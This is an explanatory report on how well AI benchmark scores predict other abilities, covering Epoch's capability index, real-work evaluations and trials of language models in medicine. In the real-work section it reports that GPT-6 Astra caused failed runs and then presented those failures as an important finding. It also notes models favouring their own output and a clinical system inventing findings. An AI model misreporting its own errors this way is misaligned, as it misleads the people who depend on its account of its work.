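The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics score thus predicts a programming score almost as well as it predicts another mathematics score. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, so the medians are more reliable than the correlation for any one pair of benchmarks.

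Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that took several of them, and a model earns a higher index score by doing well on harder benchmarks. The scale has no maximum. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

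Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used an earlier set of 39 benchmarks and reported that this one number reproduced models' actual scores very well. "Claudiness" is a joking name for the main pattern the number didn't capture, which involved how Anthropic's Claude models differ from the rest.

Such leftover patterns can reverse a ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led on the overall index by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 on a version limited to mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. The overall scores also change as results come in. By 23 October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) was reporting 169 for Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1, so a gap of two or three points on the index is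 no larger than an ordinary revision.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of the scores are missing because few models had been tested on every benchmark. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and the first component explained 90 percent of the variance in their scores.

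Much of that correlation came from models improving over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so a table that mixes the two will show high correlations even if models of the same age have little in common. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data. In Krakauer's table, release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed this trend, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. The lower figures are the relevant ones for someone choosing between models released around the same time, and they are very close to those in the worked example.

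He then divided the models into four periods. This table uses four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, every laboratory used the same method in the second period, training larger models on more text, and all abilities improved together. Laboratories then began to specialise, building models that reason at length before they answer, use tools or have extra training in programming.

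This is plausible, but there are too few models and benchmarks to establish it. Parallel analysis can't be applied to four models on four benchmarks, as Krakauer acknowledges, and it didn't support a second factor in any other period. The correlations could also have fallen because scores were nearing the maximum. When the best models all score above 90 percent on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are small and partly accidental, so the benchmark's correlations with others drop even without specialisation. Several of these benchmarks were approaching that point by late 2024.

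Krakauer also reports that, once he subtracts the first component, most pairs of benchmarks have negative correlations, averaging −0.24. Subtraction alone would produce an average close to this, though he takes it to mean that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. If all five benchmarks have equal weight, what remains of a model's scores must add up to zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark forces lower ones elsewhere. This gives an average correlation of −1/4, and the weights in his analysis were nearly equal.

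Two pairs of tests did not follow the negative pattern. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of +0.59 after the subtraction, and scores on school arithmetic and programming had one of +0.53. Hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work may therefore be partly separate abilities in language models, though 19 models is a small sample.

### Why the scores rise together

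A strong general factor can appear even if no single ability accounts for all of a model's scores. Kearns, in a thesis at the University of Oxford, argues that the factor largely reflects a model's size. Larger models, trained with more computing power on more text, do better at nearly everything, and studies of people have no such variable. A statistical analysis that leaves out size will detect a hidden quantity that raises all the scores, and a researcher may then name it general intelligence.

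Another weakness of principal component analysis, in Kearns's view, is that it ignores measurement error. Some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the marking key, and some models were trained on the questions. The method treats the resulting variation in scores as differences in ability, so its components fit the benchmarks in the table too closely and predict scores on new ones less well.

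Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which an AI model's size helps determine each of several abilities, and those abilities determine its benchmark scores, with an allowance for error. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It described the scores better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size, and predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the method based on principal components. However, the approach is difficult to apply to developers' best models because their sizes are often secret. Krakauer could find the size of only 13 of his 39 models.

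The link between size and the factor matters when a model is unusual for its size, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a prediction. If a small model has an outstanding score on one benchmark, scale can't explain the score, and special preparation for that benchmark becomes a more likely explanation.

Developers commonly train models towards popular benchmarks, and if they train towards all of them at once, those scores will rise together whether or not the model has improved at anything else. Models also learn from much the same internet text. And some benchmarks overlap so much that they effectively measure the same skill repeatedly. A table with four mathematics tests and no test of reading a floor plan will produce a strong factor that is little evidence of how well a model reads floor plans.

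Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten recent models to look for abilities that the usual benchmarks miss. The models had to complete patterns of shapes, search boxes for hidden tokens without returning to boxes they had already ruled out, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, so the general factor extended to these tests too.

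However, the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With just ten models, the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Other results also suggest that models do worse with pictures. On the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw only images and 0.989 when it also got a description in words that added no information about the boxes. Several models scored close to zero on the harder image version, while people averaged 0.878 without even a record of their earlier moves. A model's high score on written tests is therefore poor evidence of how well it would do the same task in visual form.

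### Machines built for one task

All these correlations come from general language models with broadly similar training that can attempt every test in the table. Deep Blue and AlphaZero couldn't read a science question, so the correlations can't be used to predict their science scores from their chess results.

Adding such machines to the table would change the correlations. Suppose that among 100 language models, those that play chess better also tend to be better at mathematics. If researchers add 100 chess engines, which beat every language model at chess but score zero in mathematics, the correlation across all 200 systems turns negative. Both correlations are correct, but each applies only to systems drawn from the mix used to calculate it. Epoch AI similarly notes that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

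Watson was closer to the language models because it could at least attempt any question in English, but in 2011 there was no population of similar systems to compare it with.

A general model's success at a game can be evidence of its other abilities, because general models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Mantell and Stewart report results on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. In six months the best general models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90 percent of attempts at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent. The game is nearly a decade old, so the models' training data included a lot about it. For that reason, Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of attempts at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with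 about 95 percent for top human players. Astra also scores highly in mathematics and programming, as someone who knew only its result at the game could reasonably have guessed.

Correlations calculated from ordinary models can also fail for a general model. Huan and colleagues taught a model mathematics by having it copy worked solutions, and it got worse at most other tests, where such a correlation would have predicted improvement. The more effort a developer puts into one benchmark, the less useful its model's score is as a guide to other abilities, as with a machine built for quizzes.

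### Benchmark scores and real work

Most benchmarks have short questions with answers that a program can mark. Epoch has also tested models on the kind of work its own staff do. In the round that Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models made one attempt at each task, without human help.

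In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch judged AI models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong and colleagues warn that the score does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to replacing anyone, since the requirements they met may have been the easier ones.

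The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one.

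In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors to both leaders. Again, none reached the standard for employees. The two new models roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best results came from analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

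The worked example shows that a 17-point gap between tied models is normal and doesn't mean the index has failed. If two models have the same score on one test, and that test has a correlation of 0.72 with a second test, the difference between their second-test scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.69, or nearly one standard deviation of the scores on that test. Even a perfect measure of the general factor would reduce this only to 0.75.

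Some of the gap may also be luck. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks, as in the October round, has a margin of error of about 17 points. Neither of the October summaries gives the number of graders, and if there were only a few, their views of what makes a good chart or research plan could easily favour one model's style. The tasks and the standard also come from a single organisation whose work is unusual.

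A broader test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it was weak at software engineering. Which of the two models is better at "real work" therefore depends on the field.

A correlation also reflects only the order of the models and how far apart they are, not whether any of them is good enough. Scores on a set of office tasks could correlate perfectly with an index even if every model failed the tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports results on long projects made up of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The top model, Claude Fable 5, an earlier member of the same family, met every requirement on 3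 percent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the requirements.

A figure that low is compatible with a fairly high rate of success on individual requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 85 percent chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all 20 less than 4 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 97 percent would raise the rate of finished tasks to 54 percent, so modest gains on benchmarks may eventually bring large gains at work.

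There are signs that general improvement is reaching freelance work too, from a very low start. The Remote Labor Index measures how often a model completes a real paid project, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as well as the professional who did it. The best system scored 2.5 percent when the test first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.

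### What one high score predicts

For a general model in 2026, a high score on one demanding written benchmark is good evidence that the model will do better than most others on another such benchmark, even in a different subject. The evidence is strongest for tasks that resemble benchmarks, with a clear question and a checkable answer. It is also strong when the models differ greatly in ability, such as a current model and one released two years ago.

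A benchmark score is much weaker evidence for choosing between the leading models. The correlations come from models that range from poor to excellent, while a buyer usually considers a handful near the top. If the spread of scores among those few is a third of the spread among all models, a correlation of 0.72 shrinks to about 0.33. Developers also tend to advertise the benchmarks on which a new model did best, and scores chosen for being high usually overstate how well the model does elsewhere.

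For long projects, visual tasks and work that depends on judgment, a benchmark score may still help rank models, but it can't show whether the best one is good enough. Epoch found out by trying models on one of its own tasks, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first attempts, so Epoch dropped the task from its test, and its staff now leave part of that work to the model.

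## Language models in medicine: exams, trials and clinics

General language models can attempt questions about patients without the adaptation that Watson needed. Researchers have tested the models' medical skill on written exams, in trials with doctors and members of the public, and in working clinics.

### Exam scores

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports the scores of 14 models on four public sets of multiple-choice questions in September 2026. The table compares the best score on each set with the scores of GPT-4 in 2023, human experts and MedGemma 27B, a Google model with extra medical training.

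| Questions | GPT-4 (2023) | Best model (2026) | MedGemma 27B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, from the US licensing exam | 86.1% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 87% |
| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 73.7% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 90% |
| PubMedQA, on the findings of published studies | 81.2% | 81.6% | 77.4% | 78% |
| MedBullets, practice cases for the US exam | – | 89.1% | 82.5% | – |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for the best score on both MedQA and MedMCQA. Every model, including a two-year-old one small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, passed MedQA, where the pass mark is 60 percent. But the best PubMedQA score has hardly changed since 2023, and experts are still six points ahead on MedMCQA.

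Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test Anthropic's Claude models or Google's Gemini, so the best available scores may be higher than those they report. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores for four models from 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 each scored at least 95.6 percent. Gemini did about as well on questions with images as on the rest, while the other three did significantly worse on those with images.

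These scores show that a single finished program can be good at medicine as well as at law or programming, without anyone rebuilding it for each field. They aren't evidence that skill with language turns into medical skill by itself, because general models also learn from medical textbooks and journals. Nobody has trained a model on all of human writing except medicine to see how it would do.

### General and specialised models

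Developers can fine-tune a general model on medical text to try to improve it. Early results were mixed. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that medical models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters reasoned better about clinical questions than ordinary Llama 2 models of the same sizes. But GPT-4, a general model, beat all of them.

Both results make sense if answering a question about a patient takes more than medical knowledge. A model has to follow a long description, work out which details matter and notice when two findings conflict, and it can learn much of this from text on other subjects. Medical fine-tuning adds facts to a small model but does little to improve these other abilities, and may damage them. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models mostly did no better than several general ones, though MedGemma 27B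 often came second. It suggests that the medical models lost some general reasoning ability because they were trained on too narrow a range of text. It also notes that the models differed in age and size, so the comparison can't show that medical fine-tuning is useless.

The results of *PsychiatryBench* fit this explanation. MedGemma had one of the best scores on multiple-choice questions about psychiatry, 87.4 percent. It scored 81.7 percent on writing a plan for managing a patient, while the leading general models scored about 96 percent.

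MedGemma's main advantage is that it needs little computation. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the smallest version of MedGemma needs one five-hundredth as much computation as the most demanding model in the comparison, and MedGemma beat much larger general models at interpreting medical images. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own computers may reasonably accept a slightly lower exam score.

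Products such as OpenEvidence specialise differently, by looking up guidelines and journal articles for each question and using a language model to write an answer based on them. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues concluded in a paper's title that general models "outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks". According to a reply listed in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the benchmarks were too limited to support much of a conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated answers to questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, and OpenEvidence came first on every measure.

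Specialised tools also did better in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; latest results from 2026). The study used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools. Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

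Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the effect of looking things up by testing the same models on skin diseases with and without a search system called CORA. On public exam questions, CORA raised GPT-5's score only from 92.7 to 93.0 percent. On open questions about cases published after the models' training ended, it raised GPT-5's score from 77.1 to 80.5 percent and that of a weaker model, Gemma 3, from 37.5 to 60.2 percent. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the total. They still help explain why the clinical tools have less of an advantage on exams, where the best general models already answer most questions correctly without searching.

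### Exam questions with changes

A model could do well on an exam by reasoning about the patient, by spotting which option looks right, or by remembering the question from its training. To find out which, researchers alter the question but keep its medical content the same.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, got 63 of the 68 right in their original form and 57 after the change. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 55 to 29.

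The altered questions are harder than the originals, so Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model that truly reasoned would have done equally well on both. In their example, the original answer is "Reassurance", and a test-taker only has to see that it is better than the alternatives. Once it is removed, the test-taker has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, and an unnecessary test might look acceptable. Doctors might lose marks too, but none took the altered test. Even so, Llama lost nearly half of its correct answers, so much of its original score depended on having the right answer among the options.

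The models of 2026 also depend on the answer options. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models the questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets without the options, and another model judged whether each answer matched the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent, and every model lost about 24 points or more. The two MedGemma models lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

Lucky guesses explain only part of this drop. If a model could answer 50.9 percent of the questions without options and picked at random on the rest, four options would raise its score to 50.9 + 49.1 ÷ 4, or about 63 percent, which leaves 19 points unexplained. The options can bring up a disease the model would otherwise miss, or let it rule out the three wrong answers. Some of the drop may also come from the grading, since a question about the best next step can have several sensible answers and the judge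 accepted only one.

Memory seems to matter less. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8 percent of the questions, either because it remembered them or because the options gave the subject away. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if memory explained that whole difference, it would have added only about 0.268 × 7.4, or 2 points, to the best model's score. The true effect could be larger, because a model might remember an answer but fail to reconstruct the question.

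Wu and colleagues altered real cases instead of exam questions. Doctors changed details that should not have affected the advice, producing 1,000 new versions of the 100 cases. Every model did worse on these, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general models. Irrelevant details had also lowered Watson's scores.

Language models have more trouble with ordinary hospital text than with exam questions. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a benchmark called BRIDGE, which tested 95 models on 87 tasks taken from real clinical records in nine languages. Even the strongest models were unreliable at tasks that resembled everyday clinical paperwork.

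### When members of the public ask for advice

An exam question includes all the facts a candidate needs, in medical language, whereas a person with a headache has to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 1,298 adults in Britain. They gave each participant one or two of ten written scenarios about a sick person. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

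The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

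In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, 26 points lower than when they were given the full scenario. Participants named one in their final answers less often still, by at least another 34 points. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

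Some of the failures came from the model rather than the users. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions about a scenario while its users scored under 20 percent on the scenario itself. They also replaced the human participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results.

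The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions. The three models are also old. Current models do much better on exams, but the MedQA comparison is a reason not to assume that their users do much better too.

### Doctors with a model's help

Doctors ought to get more out of a model because they know what to tell it and can judge its suggestions. Most trials have tested doctors on vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. The two groups' scores differed by only 2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone did much better than either group.

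Everett and colleagues then tried a more structured approach in *From Tool to Teammate*. They customised GPT-4 to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and point out where the two differed. Some doctors saw its assessment before giving theirs, and others saw it afterwards.

The newest of these trials tested whether GPT-5 helped clinicians diagnose hard cases of kidney disease. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 clinicians, about three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Participants proposed up to three diagnoses for each case. Those in the AI group answered first without help, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. The table shows results from all three trials. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the trials used different cases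 and marking schemes.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (GPT-4) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Participants who had GPT-5's help in that trial scored about 20 percentage points higher than the control group, but the control group had no reference sources, which makes the gain look larger than it would in a hospital. Within the AI group, accuracy rose from 25.4 to 57.5 percent after participants saw the suggestions. That increase overstates the benefit even more, because the group's first answers were 12 points less accurate than the control group's. Perhaps people try less hard when they know help is coming.

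Bentegeac and colleagues also report a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors first took a course on using AI. Doctors with a model's help scored 71.4 percent, compared with 42.6 percent for those without it. Training doctors to use a model may therefore make a large difference, but the trial did not test the effect of the course separately from that of the model.

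Doctors with a model's help have tended to do worse than the model alone, but at least one study is an exception. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students with a model's help diagnosed joint and immune diseases more accurately than either the model alone or students alone.

Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. In the randomized part of their study, Wu and colleagues had 101 American doctors each write management plans for six of the NOHARM cases. The doctors could not use AI for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. Their plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still worse than those of many AI systems working alone. Doctors who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and others never used it.

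In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental Google system, on the records of 107 real patients who might have had an inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists took part, and each patient was assessed by one cardiologist with AMIE's help and another without it. Heart specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1 percent of the assisted ones and 24.3 percent of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8 percent of the assisted assessments and 37.4 percent of the unassisted ones. But the general cardiologists reported that in 6.5 percent of cases AMIE had probably made up something clinically significant, such as an abnormality in a heart scan that the scan report did not mention.

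Help from a model can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues had 46 skin doctors answer questions, look at CORA's answers and sources, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged for themselves which answers had support, but the result is worrying for tools whose main selling point is that they cite their sources.

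Most of this evidence comes from descriptions in which someone has already collected the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were randomized trials that used real-world data. The models beat the people they were compared with in a third of comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the people more experienced. Many of the studies used models that are now obsolete, so the overall rate is out of date, but the reason realistic tasks are harder still applies to newer models.

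### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a model on ordinary patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and usually work without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the officers type their notes. Whenever an officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow one offers advice the officer may ignore, and a red one opens a warning the officer has to read before continuing.

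*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that about 29 percent of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35 percent without it. For treatment errors, the shares were about 49 and 57 percent.

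Penda had to work to get clinicians to use the tool. Treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent during the first weeks, a difference small enough to be chance, and by 13 percent after Penda improved the software and began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study with Penda and chose the doctors who did the rating. Those doctors saw only the written notes. A tool that flags gaps in the notes could improve the notes more than the care, and the largest fall, 32 percent, was in errors in recording the patient's history and examination. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

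*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at the same company, with patients' health as the main outcome. The researchers randomly gave AI Consult to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. They counted treatment as a failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

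Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 control patients but only 90 patients in the AI group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, though it added that this was not statistically significant. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result is good evidence of a benefit, and the trial found no harm caused by the tool.

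Decisions did seem to improve. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. For the treatment plan, the odds were 1.71 times as high. But when the researchers looked at specific decisions, they found no clear change in how often patients with fever got the right antibiotics, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Better notes may again account for some of the higher ratings.

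### How far language skill has reached

A large part of medicine consists mainly of reading a description of a case and recalling and combining what people have written about similar ones. General models can do this part, often better than doctors can. GPT-5 was far more accurate than a group made up mostly of kidney specialists, though nobody had rebuilt it for kidney disease. Medicine as a whole still makes different demands from processing language, and the sceptical argument about Watson relied on that difference. Watson's quiz win is no better as evidence than it was before, but anyone who concluded from Watson's failures that skill with language is of little use in medicine was wrong.

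The models can also do some of the next step, which is deciding what to do for a patient. On the NOHARM cases, many systems wrote better plans than general doctors. Trials have not shown that using the models makes patients healthier.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how doctors use the models. In the kidney trial, clinicians were wrong at first in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and in 93 of those they still did not reach the right answer. Wu and colleagues calculated that if doctors had included all the useful advice GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have been better than both the model's plans and the ones they actually produced. In the Nairobi trial, the expert panel rated about 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed only 19.5 percent of them completely.

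Some of the fault lies with the models, though. Patients have always left things out and misunderstood their doctors, so part of a doctor's skill is asking the right questions and making sure the patient understands the answer. A model that names the right disease only when given a complete description lacks that skill. The models in the Oxford study did not have enough of it, whatever they scored on exams. Giving different advice when only irrelevant details change is also a fault in the model, and the systems of 2026 still do this.

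The setting limits what even a perfect adviser could achieve. About 98 percent of patients in the Nairobi trial avoided treatment failure without the tool, so there was little room for improvement. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and a clinic with lower standards might gain more. Patients' outcomes also depend on things no adviser controls, such as whether they can afford the drugs. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was a large effect to expect from on-screen warnings. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.
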